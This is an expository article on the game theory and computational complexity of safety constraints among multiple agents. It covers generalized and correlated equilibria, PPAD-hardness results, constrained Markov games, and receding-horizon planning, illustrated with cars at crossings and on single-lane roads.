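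For many monotone games, a simple procedure finds the equilibrium. Every player takes a small step that lowers its own cost, and if the resulting profile is outside C, the computer replaces it with the nearest profile in C. Starting from (0, 0) in the sharing game with a step of 1/4 times the slope, the players reach (0.5, 0.25). The next step would take them to (0.75, 0.375), which overloads the line by 0.125, so the computer subtracts half the overload from each coordinate and gets (0.6875, 0.3125). The next profile is (0.719, 0.281), and each further step halves the distance to (3/4, 1/4).

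Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that this procedure converges. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimize xy, and player 2 chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is (0, 0), but with a step size of 1/2, each round multiplies the squared distance from it by 1.25, so the players spiral outwards. The extra-gradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, fixes this by adding a trial step. The players compute where an ordinary step would take them, measure the slopes there, and use those slopes to step from their original position. In the same game, this multiplies the squared distance by 0.8125 each round, so the players converge to the equilibrium.

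*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for games that need not be monotone. The Minty condition requires only that some profile $x^*$ in C satisfies $\langle F(x), x - x^* \rangle \ge 0$ for every x in C, so that a small step against the slopes never leads directly away from $x^*$. The algorithm encloses all such profiles in an ellipsoid and tests whether its centre is an approximate equilibrium. If not, it takes a trial step, uses the slopes there to cut away part of the ellipsoid, and repeats. Its running time grows with the number of correct digits required, whereas that of earlier methods for this condition could grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

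Checking in advance whether a game meets the Minty condition is intractable in general. Anagnostides and colleagues avoid the check by running an algorithm that returns either an approximate solution or a proof that the condition fails. The method requires C to be convex, so it doesn't apply to a rule that keeps two robots at least a metre apart.

### What "hard" means here

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Such easily checked problems include many scheduling and packing problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm despite decades of trying.

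Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but the fixed-point theorem he used gives no quick way to find one. The class PPAD contains problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by arguments of this kind, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, so any PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

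Both terms describe the worst case. Under standard assumptions, the results rule out an efficient method that works for every game of the given kind, but a solver can still succeed on the games that engineers care about, such as the eight-car merge.

### Finding any safe profile

With some shared constraints, even finding a feasible profile is hard. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result by Hans Witsenhausen, which implies that this problem is NP-hard even with two players and bilinear constraints. A bilinear constraint, such as the crash limit pq ≤ 0.01 at the crossing, is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed.

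That limit is easy to satisfy because each car has only one number to choose. Suppose instead that two players each set 30 dials between 0 and 1, and that safety requires

$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, x_i y_j \ge \alpha$$

for given numbers $a_{ij}$, some positive and some negative. Because the sum is linear in each dial, if any safe setting exists, there is one with every dial at 0 or 1. For a fixed setting of player 1's dials, player 2's best setting is obvious. But player 1 has $2^{30}$ settings, about a billion, and each additional dial doubles the number. In the worst case, no known method avoids this kind of growth.

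Engineers often have a safe profile to start from, such as all cars standing still, and Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm assumes one. This assumption is harder to justify for cars already moving at speed, because they may not be able to stop in time.

### Zero-sum games and one-sided constraints

Zero-sum games are the usual example of easily solved games. Player 1 chooses x to minimize a function f(x, y), and player 2 chooses y to maximize it. If f is convex in x and concave in y, the game is called convex-concave. Such a game is monotone, so the extra-gradient method solves it when the players share a convex feasible set.

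Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, show that a convex-concave game becomes PPAD-hard if the two players have different constraints. This is true even if f is bilinear and all constraints are linear. Their proof makes one player copy the other. Let

$$f(x, y) = x^\top G(y),$$

where G is a function of the form $G(y) = Dy + c$. Player 1 can choose any x in a box, but player 2's constraint is y = x. Player 2 therefore has no choice, and player 1 faces the slopes G(x). An equilibrium is then a solution of the variational inequality for G. Since D and c are arbitrary, G does not have to be monotone, and some choices of G encode the search for a Nash equilibrium in a general game with many players.

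When each player chooses a single number and $G(y) = y - \tfrac13$, the only equilibrium is $x = y = \tfrac13$. At any larger shared value, player 1 wants to lower $x$, and at any smaller one it wants to raise $x$. The problem is hard because the constraint $y = x$ binds only one player, like a traffic rule that makes only the driver behind responsible for the gap between cars. If it bound both players, neither could move alone, so every profile with $x = y$ would be an equilibrium and the problem would be trivial.

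The known hardness results for a constraint that both players share use a more complicated objective. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that, with a shared convex feasible set, it is PPAD-hard to find even a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small feasible change. Their objective is not convex in x, so the proof does not cover convex-concave games, although Jordan and Kamgarpour cite it together with the 2024 paper for the hardness of those games. Bernasconi and colleagues simplify the result and show that it holds when f is quadratic in x and linear in y.

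| Objective f(x, y) | Separate constraints | Shared convex constraint | Different coupled constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in x, concave in y | Efficient | Efficient | PPAD-hard |
| Nonconvex in x, concave in y | Efficient | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Nonconvex in x, nonconcave in y | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

The entries in the lower two rows refer to approximate local equilibria. The middle row isolates the effect of sharing a constraint. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) notes that the objectives in the 2021 proof are tractable when each player has its own separate set, so the hardness must come from the joint constraint. Although the constraints in these proofs are linear and a safe profile is easy to find, it is hard to find one from which neither player wants to move.

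In the bottom row, the constraint makes no difference. This was an open question until *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player can choose freely from a box. The paper on queries then proved, without relying on any unproved assumption about PPAD, that any method that learns about f only by evaluating it at chosen points needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

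### A traffic light at the crossing

Because Nash equilibria are hard to compute, the usual alternative is to let players coordinate their randomness. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a strategy profile from a known distribution and tells each player only their own strategy. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying when the others obey.

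At the crossing, a traffic light can be the mediator. It picks (go, wait) or (wait, go) with probability 1/2 each. When one car sees green, the other sees red, so the car with green gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting. The car with red gets 1 by waiting and −L by going. Both cars obey, so they never crash, and each gets 2 on average. In the mixed equilibrium at L = 8, each car gets 0.25 and they crash 6.25 percent of the time. The light also gives different roles to two cars with identical software, which identical, independent strategies cannot do reliably.

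To see why such equilibria are easy to compute, let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of (go, wait), (wait, go), (wait, wait) and (go, go). Car 1 obeys "go" if $3a - Ld \ge d$, and it obeys "wait" if $b \ge 3c - Lb$. With the matching conditions for car 2, the requirements are

$$3a \ge (L+1)d, \quad 3b \ge (L+1)d, \quad (L+1)b \ge 3c, \quad (L+1)a \ge 3c.$$

All four are linear in the probabilities, so the average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and computers can find the best one efficiently by solving a linear program. This holds for any game whose actions and payoffs fit in an explicit table.

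A mediator alone does not guarantee a safe outcome. With L = 8, the distribution a = b = 3/7, d = 1/7 satisfies all four conditions, so the cars would obey the light even though they would crash one time in seven. A car that sees green is then indifferent between going and waiting. The designer has to add the safety constraint d = 0, which is also linear. Without a mediator, the same constraint makes the safe set nonconvex.

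A designer who can find a correlated equilibrium that meets the safety limits should probably use it, because the linear program can still be solved efficiently and the players follow its recommendations out of self-interest. But such an equilibrium may not exist. In the variant where a crash gives each car a payoff of 5, both cars would ignore the light, and adding the constraint d = 0 would leave the linear program with no solution. The equilibrium definition then has to rule out unsafe moves, as it does in a GNE, which makes the computation much harder.

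### Safe deviations and their averages

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Constrained Phi-Equilibria*, a paper first presented in 2023. Each player has one or more costs that depend on everybody's actions, and each expected cost must be at most 0. A deviation is a rule that replaces each recommended action with another action or with a random choice among several, and Phi is the set of deviations allowed. A deviation is safe if it keeps each of the player's expected costs at most 0. A constrained Phi-equilibrium is a distribution that satisfies every player's constraints and from which no player gains by a safe deviation in Phi.

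Deviations have to include random choices because always switching to a better action might break the limit, while switching half the time might not.

One of their examples has two players with two actions each. For readability, let player 1 stand near or far, and let player 2 drive slow or fast. Player 1 is indifferent to everything. Player 2 gets 1 by driving fast when player 1 is near and 0 otherwise. Both players have the same cost:

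| | Player 2 slow | Player 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 near** | −1/2 | 1 |
| **Player 1 far** | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the mediator always recommends "near" to player 1, and recommends "slow" to player 2 two thirds of the time and "fast" one third. The expected cost is $-\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = 0$. Player 2 gets 1/3 and would like to drive fast more often, but that would push the cost above 0. This distribution is an equilibrium. Always recommending "far" and "slow" is also an equilibrium. The cost is then −1, and player 2 can't gain because driving fast earns nothing when player 1 is far.

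If the mediator uses each of these distributions half the time, the expected cost is −1/2, which leaves some slack in the safety constraint, and player 2 gets 1/6. If player 2 ignores its recommendations and always drives fast, player 1 is near half the time and far half the time, so the expected cost is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$. This deviation is safe and raises player 2's payoff to 1/2, so the average of the two equilibria is not an equilibrium.

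Without constraints, this cannot happen, because the deviations to check are the same for every distribution. Here, a deviation that the limit ruled out in the risky equilibrium becomes safe because of the slack from the harmless one.

Bernasconi and colleagues use the example to criticize a 2022 algorithm by Ziyi Chen, Shaocong Ma and Yi Zhou for constrained Markov games. The algorithm returns several correlated strategies with a probability for each, and it guarantees only that the players' gains from safe deviations, averaged over these strategies, are at most 0. The two equilibria in the example, with probability 1/2 each, meet this guarantee because player 2 cannot gain in either. But player 2 can gain 1/3 by deviating from the resulting mixture, and so would have good reason to disobey a mediator whose designer relied on the guarantee.

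### What an expected cost allows

The example also shows how weak a limit on expected cost can be. In the first equilibrium, the mediator recommends near and fast, the profile with cost 1, a third of the time. After player 2's deviation, that profile occurs half the time, but the constraint still holds because harmless outcomes offset its cost.

If unsafe profiles have cost 1, safe ones have cost 0 and the limit is 0, the mediator can never recommend an unsafe profile. The set of equilibria also becomes convex again. Because no profile has a negative cost, slack at one equilibrium cannot offset a violation at another, so a deviation that is safe at the average of two equilibria must be safe at both. The player gains nothing from that deviation at either equilibrium, and therefore gains nothing at the average.

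The existence proof in *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* does not cover this hard limit, because it assumes that every player can always bring each of its costs strictly below 0. According to Bernasconi and colleagues' 2025 paper, Boufous and colleagues later removed that requirement. Their result still assumes that each player always has some safe deviation, whatever the mediator recommends to the others. This assumption, like Debreu's similar one, holds for two cars at a crossing but not for three.

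### Finding the best constrained equilibrium

A designer usually wants a good equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even to approximate when there are constraints. For any fixed fraction, such as 1 percent, it is NP-hard to find an approximate equilibrium worth at least that fraction of the best one. The result applies when the amount a player may gain by deviating shrinks as the number of actions grows, and it holds even for two players who share all their constraints.

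The proof translates a problem about networks into a game. An independent set is a group of nodes in which no two are directly linked, and it is NP-hard to tell networks with a very large independent set from networks that have only small ones. In the game, a high total payoff requires player 1 to follow a particular recommendation even though it has a tempting alternative for each node in the group. Each node has its own safety constraint, which makes that alternative unsafe. If the group also contains a neighbour of the node, the alternative's expected cost falls, and the constraint may no longer rule it out. An equilibrium with a high total payoff therefore exists if the network has a large independent set, but not if all its independent sets are small.

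That construction needs as many constraints as the network has nodes. When the numbers of players and constraints are fixed, Bernasconi and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in one over the tolerance. It replaces the ban on unsafe deviations with weighted penalties, one for each constraint. This works because, for a given distribution, finding one player's best safe deviation is a linear program, so the duality gap that independent randomization can cause does not arise. Once the weights are fixed, finding the best equilibrium is also a linear program. The best weights are hard to find directly, so the algorithm tries every combination on a grid.

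The grid grows quickly with the number of constraints. Suppose there are two players, the tolerance is 0.01, and each player can always push its costs to −1/2 or lower. With one constraint, the algorithm tries 201 prices per player, or 40,401 combinations. With two constraints, it tries about 6.5 billion. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of constraints, but it is practical only for very few.

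The problem is also tractable when the number of actions is fixed and the tolerance is constant. This might suit a crossing where each car can only go or wait, but not a planner that chooses among thousands of trajectories.

The problem becomes much easier when each player's costs depend only on its own action and each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before seeing its recommendation. Game theorists call an equilibrium under the second condition a coarse correlated equilibrium. Because the other players' actions cannot affect whether a deviation is safe, averages of equilibria are also equilibria, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best one exactly. The players can also reach an approximate equilibrium by learning independently. The paper's main application is bidding under a budget. A car's own speed limit would also satisfy the condition on costs, but collision avoidance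 would not, because it depends on what other cars do.

### Finding any constrained equilibrium

*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* left open whether an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium, regardless of its quality. NP-hardness seemed unlikely because, under the paper's assumptions, an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. Two years after the paper was first presented, Bernasconi and colleagues answered the question negatively by proving that the problem is PPAD-complete. With coupled constraints, a mediator therefore no longer has a computational advantage over independent players.

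A small zero-sum game illustrates the idea of the proof. Let B be player 2's payoff matrix and −B player 1's, and let B(z) be player 2's expected payoff when both players follow the mediator's distribution z.

1. A constraint requires player 1 to use each action as often overall as player 2 does. Let h be the list of these frequencies, which is then the same for both.
2. If player 1 ignores the mediator, its only safe option is to draw its actions from h independently. It has no reason to do so if $-B(z) \ge -h^\top B h$.
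3. Player 2 has no constraint and can switch to any frequencies y. It has no reason to do so if $B(z) \ge h^\top B y$.
4. Adding the two inequalities cancels B(z) and leaves $h^\top B h \ge h^\top B y$ for every y.

The last inequality does not involve the mediator's distribution z. It means that h is a best response to itself, which is a Nash equilibrium condition for players who randomize independently. One can encode any two-player game in this condition by choosing B suitably, so an efficient way to find z would also give an efficient way to find Nash equilibria.

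As in the hardness proof for convex-concave games, the constraint applies to only one player and makes that player copy another. The result holds for two players with many actions and for many players with only a few actions and constraints each. Without the constraints, these games are easy to solve by linear programming. The proof requires fairly precise answers, with tolerances that shrink as the game grows.

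This leaves the case of a hard, shared limit unresolved. The PPAD-hardness proof requires one-sided constraints, and both that proof and the NP-hardness proof use costs that can be positive or negative. Neither proof directly covers a ban on collisions in which every profile has a cost of 0 or 1 and the limit is 0.

### When the choices are continuous

Linear programming finds correlated equilibria by assigning a probability to every combination of actions, so it needs a finite list of actions. A car that chooses its steering and acceleration from a continuum has no such list. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, prove that finding a correlated equilibrium in such cases can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even without coupled constraints.

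The proof uses a game in which player 1 picks a point x and wants it to be close to player 2's point y, while player 2 wants y to be close to f(x) for a given function f. In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. A mediator could instead spread its recommendations over several points, none of which is fixed. The proof rules this out by combining several copies of the problem in which f moves points by different fractions of the original distance. A short list of recommendations that works for all the copies must contain a point that f barely moves, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard.

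The result applies when the tolerance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows and the mediator's distribution covers only a limited number of profiles. For a fixed tolerance, polynomial-time algorithms exist, but their running time grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. A companion paper, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), adds that finding any mixture of Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard under the same limits on the output. The traffic light at the crossing is such a mixture, but it was easy to find only because both of its equilibria were obvious.

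One remedy is to protect against fewer deviations. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, consider deviations described by a moderate number of parameters, such as linear functions or low-degree polynomials of the recommended strategy. If each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, their algorithm finds, in polynomial time, an equilibrium in which no player gains from such a deviation. The 2026 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues extends this to concave payoffs, with a running time that grows with one over the tolerance. The guarantee is weaker because a player might still gain from a more complicated deviation.

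These algorithms assume that each player has its own fixed strategy set. A safety constraint that links the players breaks this assumption, and Zhang and colleagues mention that the equilibria may then no longer form a convex set, as in the example with the near pedestrian and the fast car.

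## Safety at every moment in games played over time

Cars on a road make repeated decisions, and each decision limits what they can safely do later. A state can therefore satisfy the safety constraint now but make a later violation unavoidable.

Suppose two cars drive towards each other on a single-lane road at 10 m/s each, and each can brake at 5 m/s². A car at speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 m for each of them. At a gap of 15 m, they have not collided but will, because together they need 20 m. At 25 m, they can stop with 5 m to spare if both brake in time. Each second by which a car delays braking uses up another 10 m, so their delays $d_1$ and $d_2$, in seconds, must satisfy

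$$d_1 + d_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The cars share this half second as the two players in the sharing game share the power line. If car 2 never brakes, they collide after about 1.6 seconds even if car 1 brakes immediately. So whether a 25 m gap is safe depends on what both cars do from then on.

Suppose the cars decide once per second whether to brake or coast. In the table, a choice is safe if the cars can still avoid a collision afterwards by both braking as hard as they can.

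| Gap now | Both brake | Only one brakes | Neither brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| 25 m | Safe | Crash | Crash |
| 30 m | Safe | Safe | Crash |
| 40 m | Safe | Safe | Safe |

At 30 m, either car can coast for another second but not both, so the safe choices have the same structure as in the crossing game. At 40 m the constraint does not yet restrict the cars, and at 15 m it is too late to satisfy it.

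### Fixed plans and reactions

A dynamic game has a state that changes at each step, depending on the actions of all players. An open-loop strategy sets all of a player's actions in advance, based only on the starting state. With a feedback strategy, or policy, the player chooses each action based on the current state, and so can react to what the others have done.

With open-loop strategies, a dynamic game is a one-shot game in which each player chooses a sequence of actions. An open-loop generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) is a GNE of that game. A feedback equilibrium is stricter because its policies must form an equilibrium from every state the game might reach, including those the players do not expect to reach.

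Fixed plans and feedback can lead to different equilibria. Suppose car 1 arrives at the crossing slightly before car 2, and a crash is forbidden. With fixed plans, (go, wait) and (wait, go) are both equilibria. In (wait, go), car 2 plans to enter the crossing at a set time whatever it sees, so car 1 has to stay out. With feedback, car 2 reacts to what car 1 has done. This in effect makes car 1 the leader, so it goes, and (go, wait) is the only equilibrium.

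Feedback removes the equilibrium that depends on an implausible plan, but it also rewards the car that can force the other to brake.

Fixed plans cannot adapt to surprises either. Suppose the head-on cars are 25 m apart and plan for car 1 to brake at once and car 2 to brake half a second later. If car 1 is on a wet patch and can only brake at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop, and the cars crash if they follow the plan. If car 2 notices this and brakes within a quarter of a second, they still stop in time.

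### Computing a feedback equilibrium

*The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) extends feedback equilibria to games with constraints. The definition works backwards from the last step, T. Let $V_t^i(x)$ be player i's cost from step t onwards, starting in state x.

1. After the last step, each player's value is its final cost if its constraints hold there, and infinity if they do not.
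2. At step t, each player's cost for a combination of actions is the immediate cost plus the player's value in the resulting state. It is infinite if the player's constraints fail at step t.
3. These costs define a one-shot game at every state. The policies select one GNE of that game, and the players' costs at this equilibrium become their values $V_t^i(x)$.

A solution must have a finite value for every player at the starting state. A player's value is infinite at any state from which that player's constraints will fail if everyone follows the policies. As in the head-on example, we cannot identify these states from the constraints alone, because whether a player's constraints will fail depends on how the other players act in all the remaining steps.

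The recursion can also fail if the one-shot game at some state has no equilibrium, like the corridor game in which one of the robots could always gain by moving. The policies at that state are then undefined, and so are all the values and policies that depend on them.

To avoid some of these failures, Laine and colleagues require only a local equilibrium, in which no player gains from a small change. In the corridor game, robot 1 at 0.5 and robot 2 at −0.5 form a local equilibrium, because robot 1 could gain only by jumping to the other side. The game therefore has a solution under this weaker definition, even though robot 1 would prefer to make that jump and could do so safely.

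Infinite costs also bring back the problem of the three cars that all go. When two head-on cars are 25 m apart and make decisions once per second, neither can prevent the crash if only one brakes, so "both coast" is an equilibrium. If the policies select this equilibrium, the recursion treats 25 m as a lost state, although the cars could stop in time if both braked.

Even when the equilibria exist, computing them is rarely practical. To choose well at step t, a player must know the first derivative of the others' later policies, which describes how their actions will change if the state changes slightly. Computing that derivative requires second derivatives of the policies at later steps, which require third derivatives of the policies after those, so a game with 100 steps can require derivatives of order 100.

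Laine and colleagues drop the higher-order derivatives of later policies and call the result a quasi-Nash equilibrium. The approximation is exact in games with linear dynamics and constraints and convex quadratic costs. In other games, the error can build up with each step backwards in time, and they expect the approximate and true equilibria to differ considerably. Their solver repeatedly replaces the game with a simpler linear-quadratic one and may fail to converge.

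One test of the solver is a three-car freeway game with 100 steps. Car 1 tries to move left to pass the slower car 3, while the faster car 2 approaches from behind in the left lane. Car 1 is responsible for keeping its distance from car 3, and car 2 for keeping its distance from car 1. Because neither constraint is shared, car 1 can cut in and rely on car 2 to slow down. To counter this, a second version of the game adds five times car 2's cost to car 1's.

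The solver found a solution to this "polite" version in four rounds, which shows that it can handle a nonlinear game with hard distance limits. Checking how close the solution is to a true feedback equilibrium is hard because computing one is intractable. In the solution, only car 2's distance limit binds, and only at the very end, when car 2 is exactly at the minimum distance from car 1. Because the game stops there, the solution does not show that car 2 can keep its distance afterwards.

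### When constrained equilibria exist

The theory is most complete for linear-quadratic games with open-loop strategies. In these games, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the costs are quadratic. The coupled constraints are linear too:

$$M^i x_k + \sum_j N^{ij} u_k^j + r^i \ge 0,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step k and $u_k^j$ is player j's action. As with Rosen's theorem, a minimum gap between cars fits only if their order is fixed.

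Mohapatra and Reddy (2023), in *Generalized open-loop Nash equilibria in linear-quadratic difference games with coupled-affine inequality constraints*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in games with a fixed number of steps. They assume that the joint feasible set is nonempty and bounded, that each player's objective penalizes that player's own actions, and that the constraints meet a technical non-redundancy condition. Because the constraints are linear, the feasible set is also closed and convex, as Rosen's theorem requires. Under further conditions, finding an equilibrium becomes a linear complementarity problem, in which no constraint has both slack and a positive Lagrange multiplier.

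As in the freeway example, the equilibrium of a game with a fixed end point ignores everything that happens after that point. *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints* (Mohapatra, 2026) therefore studies games that never end. The method looks for a step K after which no constraint binds. Up to K, the players' actions and the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints come from a finite linear complementarity problem. After K, the players follow the equilibrium of the unconstrained game, which brings the system to rest.

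The assumptions are demanding:

- Whenever the others' plans leave a player some way to satisfy the constraints, it must be able to do so while also bringing the system to rest at a finite cost.
- Each player must be able to stabilize the whole system alone.
- The constraints must have slack when the system is at rest.
- Certain matrix equations must have well-behaved solutions.

Even then, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium for a given starting state only if the finite problem has a solution and the constraints hold strictly from K onwards. K is not known in advance, so one has to increase it until both conditions hold.

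Mohapatra applies the method to a platoon of five vehicles with a minimum gap and limits on speed and acceleration. No single vehicle can stabilize the platoon, so each first gets a simple built-in controller. The method can find two equilibria with K = 55 but only one with K = 45, because in the other some constraints still have positive Lagrange multipliers at steps 45 and 46. The vehicles have to agree on one equilibrium, and a planner who sets K too small might not know there is a choice.

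Mohapatra leaves feedback equilibria for games of this kind to future work. According to Mohapatra and Reddy, earlier existence results for constrained feedback equilibria separate the actions that change the state from those that appear in the coupled constraints. That separation does not suit collision avoidance, where braking changes the state and also appears in the coupled constraints.

### A limit on expected cost

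Chance also affects what happens on a road, and Markov games model this by making the next state random. Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz introduced constraints into these games in 2000, and *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) credits them with the first results on constrained Markov games for any finite number of players.

In a constrained Markov game, each player minimizes its own expected cost and must keep a separate safety cost within a limit:

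$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t c_i(x_t, a_t)\right] \le d_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is the safety cost at each step, $a_t$ is the list of all players' actions, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* defines a constrained Nash equilibrium as a GNE whose constraints apply to averages over all possible runs.

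Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the run, β is 0.99 and the limit is 0.05. All three of these policies meet the limit:

| Policy | Expected discounted cost | Runs with a crash within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at the start in 5% of runs, otherwise never | 0.050 | 5% |
| Crash with probability 0.05% at each step | 0.048 | 39% |
| Always crash at step 300 | 0.049 | 100% |

Discounting makes the last policy acceptable, since a cost at step 300 has a weight of only $0.99^{300}$, about 0.049. Without discounting, the expected cost would equal the probability of a crash, but the sum of costs might be infinite in games that never end.

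*Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2023) proves that constrained equilibria exist without discounting if the game reaches a final set of states within a bounded expected time. This suits a car trip, which ends when the car arrives.

The proof that an equilibrium exists in finite games uses the same state-action frequencies as the argument that a single agent has no duality gap. When the others' policies are fixed, each player's best response solves a linear program in these frequencies. A fixed-point theorem then gives a profile in which everyone plays a best response. The equilibrium policies are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) explains that players cannot gain by also using the game's history, because when the others' policies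 are stationary, a player faces an ordinary constrained decision problem, which always has a stationary solution.

Laine and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game. This method generally fails when the limit is on expected cost, because the risk a player may take in one state depends on how much of its limit it uses up in others, including states that occur only in other possible runs.

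Extending the theory beyond finitely many states requires further assumptions. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2021) covers very general state spaces but assumes that the players' effects on rewards and on the next state add up. This excludes a crash that happens only if both cars go, because neither car adds to the probability of a crash by going alone, so the sum is still zero when both go. Their 2023 paper does not need this assumption.

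As with a mediator, a limit of 0 would make this a hard constraint. The 2023 existence theorem does not cover this case, because it requires Slater's condition, and no policy can stay strictly below a limit of 0.

### Constraints at every state

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require the constraint to hold at every state the agents visit. Let h(x) be a number that is at least 0 when state x satisfies the constraint, such as the gap between two cars. For a joint policy π, they define the safety value of a state as the lowest discounted value of h on the path that follows:

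$$V_h^\pi(x) = \inf_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1} h(x_t), \quad x_0 = x.$$

The discount factor γ helps the computation converge and does not change the value's sign. If the value is at least 0, the agents never break the constraint. If both head-on cars brake, a gap of 25 m shrinks to 10 m after one second and to 5 m after two. The lowest gap is positive, so the state is safe. A gap of 15 m shrinks to 0 m and then to −5 m, so the state is unsafe even though h is positive at the start.

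The states with a safety value of at least 0 form a controlled invariant set. A system that starts in this set stays there if the agents follow π. Control engineers call this property forward invariance and use it to define safety. Agents may also choose other actions, as long as the next state stays in the set. Unlike a limit on expected cost, this rule can be checked one state at a time, without adding up risks from different runs.

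The best joint policy gives the largest controlled invariant set, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Li and Azizan therefore let the agents take turns, each switching to the action that gives the highest safety value while the others' latest policies stay fixed. This value never falls, and the process ends when no agent can raise it alone.

The resulting set may be smaller than the largest one, and it can depend on the starting policy, the order of turns and how the designer chooses h to measure danger. Suppose h is 1 if there is no crash and −1 if there is one. At 25 m, if both cars start with a policy of coasting, they crash by the second step even if one of them brakes. Braking alone doesn't improve the result for either car, so both keep coasting, even though they could have stopped if both had braked. If h is instead the gap between the cars,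 braking alone makes the overlap smaller, so one car switches to braking, and the other then has a reason to brake too.

Each agent has a second policy for the task. Inside the safe set, agents take turns choosing the highest-reward action that keeps the next state in the set. Outside it, they follow the safety policy. An agent inside the set always has a permitted action because it can at least repeat its current one. Li and Azizan prove that this process converges to a GNE in which staying in the safe set is the shared constraint.

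This result applies to cooperative agents, who all have the same objective. The proof requires that the common reward never fall when an agent improves its policy. If agents have different objectives, one agent's improvement can lower another's reward, and they may keep reacting to each other without settling. The result therefore fits a fleet with a single goal much better than cars that compete for the same gap. The safe set also depends on everyone following the agreed rules. Guaranteeing a car's safety whatever other cars do requires a worst-case analysis.

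The proof also requires finitely many states and actions and exact calculations. Li and Azizan's practical version uses neural networks and a penalty for violating the safety constraint, and they note that it loses the strict guarantee. They tested it on simulated robots whose joints they divided among two to four agents. It earned much higher rewards than two earlier safe-learning methods without more safety violations, but the agents in these tests had no conflicting interests.

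The theory extends to random dynamics if the constraint must hold with probability 1. A joint action is then permitted only if every next state with positive probability is in the safe set. If every state is possible at each step, however unlikely, a single unsafe state makes the safe set empty.

### Planning a few seconds ahead

Real vehicles usually plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the first step, and then plan again from the new state, rather than solving the game to its end. This is called model predictive control. It is recursively feasible if having a feasible plan now guarantees that there will be one at the next step.

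Short plans do not guarantee this. If the head-on cars plan one second ahead from a gap of 25 m, they can both coast, since the gap will still be 5 m. A second later, no plan avoids a crash. Planning two seconds ahead from 35 m also fails. The plan "coast, then brake" is allowed because it ends with a gap of exactly 0, but each car is still moving at 5 m/s. After the first second, the cars are 15 m apart and cannot stop in time.

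The usual solution is to require the plan to end in a state from which the agents can stay safe. For the two head-on cars, the final gap must be at least $(v_1^2 + v_2^2)/10$, a coupled condition that the cars have to satisfy together. *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (2026) instead gives each agent a fixed share of the coupled condition at the end of the plan. For example, each car could get half the road and have to be able to stop before the midpoint.

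With these shares and suitable costs at the end of the plan, the method is recursively feasible for every disturbance within a known bound. It also brings the agents close to a variational equilibrium, but the proof of this convergence requires the game to have a potential function, so it does not cover every conflict of interest.

Other methods change the constraints as the game proceeds. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) restricts race cars to states from which they can continue safely, and guarantees recursive feasibility with respect to the track and the opponent's actions. It also replaces the hard constraints with exact penalties, so the planner always has a solution.

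*NashOpt* (2025), a software library for computing GNEs, likewise lets each agent exceed shared limits with a linear penalty, while limits on the agents' own actions stay hard. This keeps the solver from failing at a critical moment, but its solution may violate the shared limits.

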